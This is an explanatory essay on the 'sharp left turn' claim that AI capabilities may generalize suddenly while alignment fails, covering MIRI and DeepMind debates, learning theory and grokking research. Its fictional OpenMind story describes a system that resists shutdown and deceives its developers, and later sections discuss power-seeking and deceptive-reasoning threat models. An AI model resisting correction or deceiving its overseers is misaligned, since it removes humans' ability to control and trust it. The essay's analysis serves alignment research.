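# The Sharp Left Turn: The Claim That AI Capabilities Will Suddenly Generalize

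## What the sharp left turn claim says

The sharp left turn is a predicted event in which an AI system begins to work well in subjects far outside anything its developers trained it on, and the methods that had kept it doing what they wanted stop working at about the same time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, named the event in a mid-2022 post titled *A central AI alignment problem*.

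Soares gives the Moon landing as an example. Human brains evolved for quite different problems, but they were good enough at physics and engineering to reach the Moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering. He expects that some AI will likewise master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats, and well enough that it "more-or-less singlehandedly threatens the entire world". A later essay, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, uses the same idea to define general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory although evolution never selected for either.

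These systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers start with random weights, feed in an example and compare the network's output with the output they wanted. A single number, the loss, measures the error. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and the training program moves each weight a little that way. In symbols, w becomes w − η(∂L/∂w), where L is the loss and η is a small step size. This procedure is called gradient descent. After enough repetitions, the network does the task, although no engineer wrote down how.

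The training distribution is the range of situations and tasks in the examples a network learns from. A network trained on photographs of streets by day will usually handle a new street by day, because it resembles the training examples. A street at night is some way outside the distribution. Good performance on material unlike the training examples is called out-of-distribution generalization, and the sharp left turn is an extreme case of it.

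An AI system's capability is what it can accomplish, and its alignment is the degree to which it pursues what its developers intend. Soares illustrates the difference with a problem from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, which is to get an AI to place two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular level, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell takes enormous capability. If the AI copies a strawberry rather than doing something else, this shows that its developers can direct it. If it then stops, this shows that it is corrigible, meaning roughly that it stays within limits and lets its operators correct it or switch it off. Being directable and being corrigible are both parts of alignment, and a system could have all of the capability without either of them.

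Language models answer questions about moral dilemmas roughly as well as they answer other questions. Soares does not consider this much evidence for or against progress on alignment. He thinks such answers show knowledge of what people consider right, but leave open what a system will try to do once it has many more options.

### Where the idea came from

The argument appeared in print in June 2022, shortly before it got its name, in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-like breadth of ability, to kill everyone. Several of the reasons concern the difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which it is used. Developers cannot teach a system to behave well in lethal situations by letting it kill people and then marking the result as an error, so they must train it in safe conditions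 and hope that the good behaviour carries over. A million failed attempts at a huge real-world engineering project would also be too expensive, so a system able to carry one out must have acquired the ability on cheaper tasks. Both the ability and the good behaviour therefore have to generalize far beyond the training distribution. Yudkowsky concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

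Soares's post elaborates on that item, as Steven Byrnes notes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a long review of the debate. Soares predicts that systems will at some point start "to work really well in domains really far beyond the environments of their training", especially domains that let someone reshape the world as humans have and chimpanzees have not. He says he is summarizing his position here, not arguing for it. His brief reason is that many different kinds of training push a system towards the same effective ways of thinking, while nothing pushes comparably hard towards the goals its developers intend.

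A short story about a fictional laboratory, OpenMind, shows what he expects this to look like to the people building the systems. OpenMind trains its systems in many video games and simulated environments and finds that they readily pursue objectives stated in English. It trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for being switched off, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for leaving the world mostly undisturbed. It also trains them on moral dilemmas, with good results. The staff conclude that alignment was easy after all. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely, and that training still holds after the turn because it makes the system think more accurately. But the training to accept shutdown stops working, and the system starts to avoid being switched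 off and to deceive the staff where deception is useful.

The story is uncomfortable because OpenMind tested its systems honestly and they passed, but the staff took all their measurements before the sharp left turn.

### Five claims that can come apart

In August 2022 four researchers at the AI company DeepMind took the prediction to pieces. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, distinguished three main claims and two optional additions, each of which would make the danger greater:

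- **Claim 1.** Capabilities generalize far: an AI system performs impressively in new domains for which nobody optimized it, with no tuning for each domain.
- **Claim 1a (optional).** Capabilities in the different domains all generalize at the same time.
- **Claim 1b (optional).** They do so in a discrete phase transition, as opposed to continuously.
- **Claim 2.** Alignment techniques that worked before will fail during the transition, so that developers need techniques of a different kind.
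- **Claim 3.** Humans cannot intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system, either because they do not notice in time or because they notice and cannot make progress fast enough.

Claim 1 is that AI developers are likely to find and build a mind with this kind of reach. This is stronger than the claim that such a mind can exist, which humans already prove. Someone could deny claim 1 and still be worried, because AI could become just as powerful through separate training in biology, programming, persuasion and so on, with little carrying over between them. Claim 1 would then be false, but claim 3 might still be true if competing companies would not stop.

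An argument can also use one of the two optional claims without the other. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* relies on something close to claim 1a but not on claim 1b. It compares AI progress to chess ratings. As a player's rating climbs steadily past an opponent's, the player's chance of winning goes from slight to near certain over a fairly short range. An AI's chance of outwitting humanity could rise in the same way even if its underlying ability improved smoothly. The essay does assume that the dangerous capabilities all correlate strongly with the system's overall intelligence, so that they would tend to rise together. It mentions only as a caveat that researchers might have time to study these capabilities in isolation if they arrived at different times or in different models.

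A reader's question to Soares under his post shows why claim 1b matters. If capabilities grow gradually, developers can keep supplying corrective training. Each time the system strays slightly outside its training distribution and misbehaves, they fix the fault before it strays further, so alignment keeps up with capabilities. The reader saw two ways this could still fail. The system's outputs might become too hard for humans to judge, so nobody could tell what to correct, or a less careful developer might increase capability all at once. A gradual transition would therefore help a good deal with alignment but would not guarantee it.

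Claim 2 has opponents who accept that capabilities will generalize. Byrnes's review discusses a 2024 post by Beren Millidge with the title "Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities", which turns Yudkowsky's conclusion round. Milder doubts turn up in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, where eight members of that team give unsigned verdicts on Yudkowsky's list. One of them mostly agreed that alignment has no simple core of the kind that intelligence is supposed to have, but thought that "help this agent" looked like a fairly simple one. Another asked why anyone should count on good behaviour carrying over to dangerous situations when developers could train for what they want in those situations directly. (Yudkowsky's answer would presumably be that a failure there leaves nobody to do the correcting.)

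"We may be able to see sharp left turns coming", a post by Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda listed on the Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page, responds to claim 3 in its title. A person can expect the turn and think it will break existing safeguards, yet believe that careful measurement would give warning. Warning is not enough, however, because claim 3 also covers the case in which people see the problem and fail to solve it. The DeepMind team was divided on this point. Some members thought a worldwide agreement not to build AGI would be very hard to reach, though one of them considered cooperation among Western laboratories feasible and possibly sufficient.

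Some of the same eight people accepted parts of the claim without accepting the whole. One of the items they accepted most readily was Yudkowsky's point that capabilities spread beyond their intended scope. For example, any method good enough to drive red cars will also drive blue ones. Yet one respondent mostly rejected another item because it relied on the sharp left turn, "which doesn't seem that likely to me". Another mostly agreed that capability gains would be rapid and would break many safeguards together, but added that "fast need not imply discontinuous". A third doubted that gains would be fast but accepted that fast ones would break things. These are the opinions of eight colleagues at one company, and the team noted that its ratings mixed up whether a statement was true with how much it mattered for the risk. They are still good evidence that informed people judge the claims separately.

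Krakovna later revisited the decomposition and compared the sharp left turn with a broader threat model that DeepMind's alignment team had adopted as its consensus, in which an AI acquires the wrong goals in training and then seeks power. On her account, the sharp left turn is a special case of this model. The broader model needs claims 1 and 3, but it does not require generalization to be simultaneous or discontinuous. In place of claim 2, it probably needs only the weaker claim that existing techniques fail in some way on more powerful systems, for instance because the tools for inspecting a network miss deceptive reasoning. Even strong evidence against a sudden jump would therefore count against the full sharp left turn claim but leave most of the broader concern intact.

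### What the claim does not include

Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean something more like "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous" than recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself, the improved version makes further improvements, and so on. Readers often equate the two, as he anticipated. He writes that recursive self-improvement could happen and is one way to take the turn, but not the main thing he means. His evidence again comes from humans, who outstripped the other animals without the understanding of their own minds, or the control over them, that such redesign would take.

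One commenter under Soares's post objected that although individual humans cannot improve themselves recursively, humanity did. Language let many brains work on one problem, writing let them store knowledge outside their heads, and each advance helped to produce the people and inventions behind the next. Whether the human case counts as self-improvement therefore depends on whether one looks at the person or the species. Even for the species, though, it differs from the usual picture of an AI rewriting its own code, because nobody redesigned a brain.

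The distinction was still causing confusion in 2025, when Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The critic Clara Collier objected that their whole case depended on a runaway intelligence explosion that they barely defended. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, points out that in the book's disaster scenario, AIs cannot improve themselves much until after humanity has lost control, and that Soares and Yudkowsky chose this to show that the argument works without an explosion.

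The claim also gives no date. Soares says only "at some point". MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) discusses timing on other grounds, arguing that the leading companies are trying to build AI that can do anything a human can and that recent progress seems to have brought this within reach. A person could accept or reject the sharp left turn claim whether they think AGI is imminent or fifty years away.

Rapid progress is also different from a sharp left turn. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from fast progress, which people often conflate. Progress is discontinuous if it switches to a new mode of growth, visible as a step in capability or in its rate of change. It is fast if a single mode of growth is very steep. Neither term specifies where the new abilities come from, which also matters for the sharp left turn. If developers doubled a system's skill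 every month by adding training material for one field after another, progress would be very fast, but the system would not have generalized far. Soares predicts competence in fields for which there was no such material.

Soares concedes that this prediction is hard to test. He expects AI systems to do better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, and he has said in advance that such results will not reassure him. He says he could be swayed by a real technical understanding of how intelligence works, or by seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn. He does not specify the thresholds, but hopes to recognise them when he sees them. He says he does not find it convenient that most of the early evidence he expects is evidence people have already seen, which means those who were sceptical in 2022 will probably remain sceptical until it is too late.

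## Shared structure in the world as a reason to expect general problem-solving

Soares and Yudkowsky expect a single AI system to become good at many subjects because they think the subjects have a great deal in common. A doctor looking for the cause of a fever and an engineer looking for the cause of a crash both make guesses, work out what each guess implies, and drop the guesses that the evidence contradicts. A system that learned to do this well in some subjects might not have to learn it again for the next one. The argument has five steps:

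1. Many domains obey common regularities. Causes come before effects, for instance, and large problems often divide into smaller ones.
2. Training on many tasks therefore rewards the same lessons about forming beliefs and choosing actions.
3. One method that captures those lessons is simpler than a separate method for every domain.
4. Training tends to find the simpler solution.
5. The method then works in domains that the training never included.

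People in this debate call the method a core of general intelligence, meaning a compact way of forming beliefs and choosing actions that works in almost any domain. Nobody has written one down. Proponents argue that the world's shared structure makes such a core possible and that training will produce one.

### The attractor well

Soares writes that good capabilities "form something like an attractor well". An attractor is a state that a system reaches from many different starting points, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts. The starting points are different kinds of training, and the bottom of the bowl is accurate and useful thinking. A network trained on video games and a network trained on chemistry both reduce their error by predicting better, so both should move in the same direction. As evidence, Soares cites natural selection, which found general intelligence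 without foresight. He also thinks a system can become formidable long before it reaches the bottom, since humans far surpass chimpanzees at a huge variety of skills and are still nowhere near ideal reasoners.

Soares compares good thinking to arithmetic. Suppose four people empty bags of 3, 4, 5 and 8 apples onto a table, and two people then divide the pile equally. Each gets 10 apples. The same holds for coins or bricks, because a few simple laws cover all such cases. Someone who had only memorized the answers for apples would not know what to do with bricks, while someone who could add and divide would only have to count them. He thinks the lessons of good thinking rest on a similarly simple logical structure.

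Arithmetic is a favourable example, though, because its laws completely determine the answer once somebody has counted the bricks. The rules for weighing evidence do not by themselves determine which drug cures malaria, so a perfect reasoner who knew no biology would still have to gather a lot of evidence.

Yudkowsky supplies a mechanism for the pull towards the bottom of the bowl. Item 21 of *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, starts from the idea that the question of what the environment is really like has something close to a single answer. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." If a network that forecasts the weather treats falling air pressure as a sign of sunshine, its forecasts will often be wrong, the loss will be high, and gradient descent will change the weights responsible. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning one level up, to the way a system revises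 its beliefs. A faulty way of learning from evidence also produces bad predictions, and gradient descent can repair it in a manner that fits with everything else the system uses to predict. (He thinks that nothing corrects a system's goals in this way, which is why Soares calls the goal a free parameter of the well.)

In item 22, Yudkowsky adds the claim that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated cognitive machines work, and why general intelligence exists instead of many unrelated special-purpose solutions. He ties this core to "low-entropy high-structure environments", meaning surroundings far more orderly than chance would make them, and credits it with getting humans to the Moon. He doesn't derive the claim or describe the core in that item. The Moon landing is weak evidence that the core is simple, because a human brain could be both general and very complicated.

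### What a general method would save

Numbers make it easier to examine the claim that one method is simpler than many. One standard measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. Nobody can measure this for a real network's abilities, so the figures below are invented.

In a hypothetical example, a separate method for each domain requires 60 units of complexity per domain. A general method requires 1,000 units once, plus 10 units per domain to handle that domain's peculiarities.

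| Number of domains | Separate methods | General method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Each further domain | 60 | 10 |

For a system that has to cover ten domains, the general method needs more complexity than separate methods do. The two need the same amount at 20 domains, where 60 × 20 equals 1,000 + 10 × 20. At 100 domains, the general method needs a third as much. The last row matters most for the sharp left turn, because a system that already has the general method needs only 10 more units to cover a new domain, instead of 60.

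Training may not find a simpler solution even if one exists. Gradient descent reduces error, and a network with a hundred separate methods may already make very few errors. Any preference for simplicity has to come from elsewhere in the training procedure, such as a penalty on large weights. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, each of which must lower the loss. Half of a general method might be useless, in which case no series of small improvements would lead from the hundred separate methods to the single general one.

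The table also gives no reason to expect a sudden change. The totals cross at 20 domains without a jump in either, and training could replace a network's separate methods one at a time. Researchers have seen small networks switch rather abruptly from memorized answers to a general rule, an effect called grokking, but this reflects how those networks train and can't be inferred from the table.

The result depends most on the invented figure of 10 units per domain. If the general method needed 55 units of special knowledge for each domain, it would save only 5 units per domain and would need 200 domains to make up for its fixed 1,000 units. At 100 domains it would need 6,500 units, more than the 6,000 for separate methods. The break-even point is the fixed amount divided by the saving per domain, so someone who thinks that domains share little should expect the general method to break even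 only over a very large number of domains.

### Why the no-free-lunch theorem is not a refutation

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning algorithm performs better than any other when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems of a particular type. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often cite these theorems to argue that there is no general-purpose algorithm.

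An example with four lamps shows why the theorem is true. Each lamp is either on or off, so there are 16 possible arrangements. A learner sees three of the lamps and has to predict the fourth. Whatever it sees, exactly two arrangements fit, one with the fourth lamp on and one with it off. If all 16 arrangements are equally likely, every rule for predicting the fourth lamp is right half the time, so guessing that it matches the others works no better than guessing the opposite.

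If three real street lamps are lit, it is probably dark, and the fourth is probably lit too. The theorem depends on giving equal weight to every conceivable arrangement, and almost all of them have no pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that all but a tiny fraction of data strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Counting short programs shows that fewer than one in a thousand binary strings can be shortened by more than ten digits. A world drawn at random from all such strings would contain nothing to learn. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) therefore calls the equal weighting absurd for any real situation.

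If simple problems get more weight than complicated ones, some learning algorithms do better on average than others. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* proves this for classification problems, and describes algorithms that do very well on all structured problems without favouring any one class of them. These algorithms are impractical because a computer can only approach their answers in the limit. The argument also assumes that the world is orderly. The *Treatise* relates this assumption to what David Hume called the uniformity of nature, which he said people take for granted without a valid reason. Anyone who trains a neural network makes the same assumption, so it is an odd one for a critic of the sharp left turn to dispute.

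The no-free-lunch theorem therefore does not refute an argument about a structured world, but this gives Soares only limited support. It leaves room for a general learning procedure, which AI developers already have. Gradient descent trains networks to recognize speech, play games and predict the shapes of proteins, and the 2023 work argues that the built-in preferences of neural networks suit the problems people care about. A general training procedure could still produce only specialized networks, while the sharp left turn requires the trained network itself to contain a general method.

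### What competent agents must know

Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind make part of the argument precise by establishing what an agent must have learned to perform well under a wide enough range of conditions.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that has to cope with changes in its surroundings. Its example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor cannot experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. That knowledge is a causal model, a record of which things affect which, and with what probabilities. The hospital's files may show that a cough and an infection occur together, but the doctor needs a causal model to predict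 that cough syrup will stop the cough without curing the infection.

An agent's regret is how far its expected success falls short of the best possible. A "local intervention" sets, shifts or swaps the values of a variable without regard to the other variables. The theorem assumes that the agent's regret stays below some small amount δ after every local intervention and every random mixture of them. In almost all environments, the agent's decisions are then enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences its success. The errors in the model grow in proportion to δ when δ is small and vanish when the agent is optimal. The proof derives the model's probabilities by varying the mixture of interventions and finding the points where the agent's best decision switches.

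The result depends on two demanding assumptions. First, the agent must cope with interventions on all the variables in its environment. No real system does this, but Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model. Second, the agent's decision must not affect the environment that determines its success, which holds for a system that classifies X-rays but not for one that drives a car. Richens and Everitt think this second assumption mostly simplifies the proof.

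*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that do change their surroundings. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can always see which state it is in, every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. Each of the agent's goals is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

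Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of any such agent contains a model of its environment. If an action really leads to a certain state with probability P, then an observer can work out an estimate of P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent that can handle goals of depth 51. The same bound holds for an agent with a failure rate of 90% if it can handle goals of depth 501. Even an unreliable agent must therefore have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of goals. To extract the model, one offers the agent two incompatible goals and sees which it pursues, much as a gambler's choice between two bets reveals which outcome the gambler thinks more likely.

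The same work also shows, however, that an optimal agent need not have learned any of these probabilities if it only has to bring about the right state with its very next action. So the need to model the world comes from goals that take several steps.

Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantees about them, but the extracted models were accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses environments that the agent can only partly observe, which the 2025 proof did not cover.

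The 2025 proof only requires the agent to be good at a small set of n fairly simple goals of depth n, rather than at every goal of that depth. Richens and colleagues conclude that learning to do certain sets of simple tasks implies enough knowledge of the world, in principle, to generalize to any task. This comes close to the attractor argument and would help Soares's case, since it gives a reason why training on a limited set of tasks could prepare a system for many others.

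But "any task" here means any task in the same environment. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. An alphabetical telephone directory contains the information needed to find out who has a given number, but it is not much help for looking that up. If the environment were the entire world, the agent would need a model of the entire world. But the theorem would then be assuming an agent that was already competent at goals all over the world, which is what the argument for the sharp left turn is trying to establish.

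Both theorems show that a competent agent must have certain knowledge, but they do not show that training will produce a competent agent. Richens and Everitt write that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the agent cannot learn one that its data leave undetermined. For example, the statistics of coughs and infections in the hospital's files are, on their own, compatible with infections causing coughs and with coughs causing infections, and more files of the same sort would not show which is true.

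The theorems also concern knowledge of a particular environment rather than a method for dealing with any environment. A doctor who meets their conditions must know a lot about medicine, but the theorems don't show how well that doctor would repair an engine. The results do support the idea that very different kinds of training must instil much the same facts about the world if they produce broad competence in it. They don't show whether a single compact method lies behind those facts.

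### Whether different networks come to represent the world alike

If many kinds of training teach the same lessons, then networks trained differently should come to resemble one another internally. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the representations in networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in the cave, who see only shadows of the real world on the wall. Pictures and text would be two kinds of shadow, and the networks would be recovering the reality behind them.

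They gave three reasons to expect convergence, and these are close to the steps of the attractor argument:

- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possibilities.
- **Capacity.** If a best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to be able to express it.
- **Simplicity bias.** Deep networks tend towards simple ways of fitting their data, and larger ones more so.

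To test the idea, Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. The score was the average share of items that appeared on both lists. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores when compared with vision models, though neither had trained on the other's kind of data. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the ones that could do more tasks also had more similar representations.

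The agreement between language and vision reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with most of the differences still to explain. They also noted that people often design AI systems to imitate human thinking and choose designs that suit the available hardware, so some of the similarity might come from designers' habits rather than the structure of the world.

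Later tests have mostly narrowed the claim. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspected that the original collection of 1,024 pictures was too small. A photograph of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in two models simply because the collection contains only one other car. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make of car, so the models no longer agree. For one pair of models, the agreement score fell from 0.135 on the small collection to 0.008 on a collection of 15 million. Agreement between models of the same kind, such as two vision models, held up as the collection grew. Stronger language models had agreed more with vision models, but this trend levelled off for recent ones. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text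 models share broad categories but arrange the details within each category differently.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem with how convergence is measured, which could make larger networks seem to converge when they did not. Measures that compare the overall arrangement of two representations give unrelated networks higher scores when the representations are longer lists of numbers. Researchers also commonly compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each picture went with the wrong caption, measured how much similarity remained by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. The convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. The representations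 still matched on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

Koepke and colleagues think this surviving agreement is the same coarse overlap they found themselves, because in a collection of about a thousand items even the nearest neighbours are not very near. Others think Gröger and colleagues went too far. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), earlier comparisons between local and overall agreement changed both the scale of the structure and the kind of property compared at once. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) repeated the correction for chance using Huh and colleagues' data preparation, and found that overall agreement still followed its original trend with language-model size. It calls the question of overall convergence open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that there is no consensus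 even on what the representations would be converging to.

Both the effect and its proposed causes are unsettled. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) still lists the simplicity bias and the influence of training on many tasks as hypotheses. This matters for the attractor argument, because a bias towards simple solutions is its main reason to expect training to find the general method when separate ones would also work.

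Current evidence favours a modest version of shared structure. Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text learn some of the same broad categories, such as cars and dogs, presumably because these exist in the world. Sharing categories does not imply sharing a method of thinking. Two networks could agree perfectly on which photographs resemble each other even if only one of them could plan a journey. Networks can also behave alike when their representations do not match, as in 2025 work by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, both cited by Koepke and colleagues. Weak convergence therefore gives the attractor argument less support than strong convergence would, but does not disprove it.

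### If the shared structure is thin

A critic can accept that the world is orderly and that some rules of good thinking apply everywhere, but doubt that these rules contribute much to solving problems. The rules might fit in a short book, while organic chemistry fills a library, mostly with details of how particular substances behave, and tax law fills another library that has almost nothing in common with the first. On this view, an expert is mainly someone who knows many specific facts, and a system with excellent general habits of thought would still be useless in a field whose facts it lacked. In the illustration, each domain would then require closer to 55 units than 10.

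Huh and colleagues come close to this objection when they discuss the limits of their own hypothesis. They say that a system that predicts protein structure and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and that a specialized system may do better with shortcuts that are useless elsewhere. They expect convergence only among systems that have to perform well on many tasks. The theorems on agents can also support the objection, since they tie broad competence to detailed knowledge of how a particular environment works. Richens and colleagues infer that training an agent to generalize widely in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world, and possibly much harder.

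The natural reply is that a general learner can acquire the specific knowledge for itself, as people did for rocketry over centuries of mathematics, chemistry and failed launches. Training must then supply some of the knowledge each domain requires, but the system can pick up the rest later by reading, experimenting and reasoning. The organic chemistry literature may be enormous, but if the system can read it, gradient descent does not have to encode it in the weights. The argument requires only that the part supplied by training be small.

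This reply defends the general method by changing what it does. In the last step of the argument, the method worked in domains the training never included. Now the system has to study a new domain first, and how soon it becomes dangerous there depends on how fast it can study. That could be very fast if people have already written the knowledge down, but if nobody has it yet, the system may need practice in the domain itself. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude that in domains too complex or unpredictable to model in advance, an agent will have to do some of its learning on the spot, and how quickly it learns is limited by how fast it can interact with its environment.

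## How separate skills could merge into a general method during training

Gradient descent may not find a general method, even one simpler than many separate methods, if a partly formed version doesn't improve performance. Supporters of the sharp left turn claim have proposed a way training could still produce such a method, and researchers have observed a similar process in small networks.

### From rules of thumb to one procedure

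A reviewer on the discussion site LessWrong, commenting on Soares's post, imagines a network in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the system tries actions and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The account has four steps:

1. The network starts as a loose collection of heuristics, rules of thumb that each work in some situations.
2. Training strengthens the heuristics that help most, so they determine more of what the network does.
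3. Some heuristics are better than others at achieving long-term goals. This tends to raise the score, so the network as a whole becomes more like them.
4. The collection gives way to one coherent procedure, either because the best parts gradually take over or because the network switches to a different solution.

Suppose a network learns to escape from mazes in many video games. One part of it follows the left-hand wall, another heads towards bright areas, and a third keeps a rough map and compares a few routes. Wall-following fails in mazes with loops, and heading towards bright areas doesn't help in dark ones, but the map helps in nearly every game. Training therefore improves the map and gives it more influence, until the other two parts add very little. The network might then cope with a maze unlike any in its training, because making a map does not depend on what the walls look like.

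The reviewer suggests that training could pull a network towards a general solution while the network is still far from that solution. A network with two weights shows how this could look from outside. The input is 1, and the network multiplies it by a and then by b, so the output is ab. The correct output is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − ab)². Gradient descent changes a in proportion to b(1 − ab), and b in proportion to a(1 − ab).

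If both weights start at 0.01, the output is 0.0001, and each weight hardly moves because the other is so small. As they grow, each speeds up the other's growth. With very small steps, the output takes about equally long to rise from 0.01% to 1% of the correct value, from 1% to 50%, and from 50% to 99%. Someone watching only the output would see almost no change for the first third of training and then a steep climb, although both weights moved smoothly throughout.

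A half-built general method could grow in the same way, provided that it already lowers the error slightly.

Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind suggested a version in which training finds a general method of learning that replaces the heuristics for particular domains and greatly speeds up learning. The network in the example would then not only make maps well but also work out, from the first few minutes of any game, what helps in that game. Such a method might also work in games without mazes.

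The reviewer mainly worries that nothing in this process preserves the goals of the old collection of skills. The reviewer also admits that they haven't worked on the problem and don't understand it well, so the account is intuition about training rather than a finding. One commenter asked Soares whether cases such as grokking and induction heads could test his theory, or whether he expected the generalization behind the sharp left turn to exceed any that occurs earlier in training.

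### What grokking shows

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described networks that first memorized answers to modular arithmetic problems and only later switched to a general rule. Modular arithmetic works like a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock because the count starts again at 12.

They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on tables of such calculations. One table covered division with 97 numbers. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could not use the digits. It trained on half of the roughly 9,300 equations and had to fill in the rest. Within 1,000 steps, it answered nearly all the training equations correctly. After 100,000 steps, it still did badly on the others, so it had presumably memorized the training answers. By about a million steps, it answered the unseen equations almost perfectly.

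Graphs of grokking often show training steps on a logarithmic scale, which makes the change look more abrupt than it was. If a graph of a million-step run used a linear scale, the stretch from 100,000 to a million steps would fill nine tenths of its width.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network of this kind had learned. Theirs added numbers modulo 113, so that the count started again at 113, and it trained on 30% of all possible pairs. The finished network treated addition as rotation around a circle. It represented a number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113, and combined two numbers with the identity

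cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

For each possible answer c, the network then computed cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. With a single value of w, some wrong answers would score almost as well. The network therefore added the results for five values of w, because only the correct answer scores highly on all of them. The procedure works for every pair of numbers, including the 70% that were not in its training data.

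Once Nanda and colleagues knew the procedure, they could trace how it had developed. They measured how well the network did with only the five rotations, and how much worse it did on its training pairs without them. The network memorized the training pairs in roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, the rotations took shape, but performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. It improved sharply only in the last 4,600 passes or so, as the network lost its memorized answers.

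A critic can point out that the general method was developing for more than half of the training before it had any visible effect, so an observer could have seen the change coming. A defender of the sharp left turn can reply that Nanda and colleagues designed their measurements after analyzing the finished network. They knew to track five rotations only because they had already discovered that the network added numbers by rotating them. Developers of a large model have no comparable description of the general method, so they may not know what to measure.

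The memorized answers caused no errors on the training pairs, so errors can't explain why they disappeared. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the disappearance to a penalty on large weights, which many training procedures include. A circuit is a part of a network that does a particular job. A circuit that memorizes needs larger weights for each further example it stores, but a circuit that follows a rule does not. Above some critical number of examples, the rule gives equally confident answers with smaller weights, so the penalty favours it. The network memorizes first only because it learns to memorize faster than it learns the rule. The same reasoning applies to the break-even point between separate methods and a general one, with domains in place of examples.

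The explanation also yielded a new prediction, that a network that has grokked should go back to memorizing if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical number. Varma and colleagues tried this, and the network's accuracy on unseen examples collapsed. A network can therefore lose a general method it has already learned if its training data no longer favour that method.

The long delay may not be essential to grokking either. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, published in 2023, reports that a few changes known to stabilize training, such as adding layers that keep a network's internal values within a steady range, greatly shorten the delay between memorizing and generalizing. The delay is thus partly a result of unstable training. This makes grokking weaker evidence for a sudden jump, but it is still evidence that a rule can displace memorized answers, which the first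 claim about the sharp left turn depends on.

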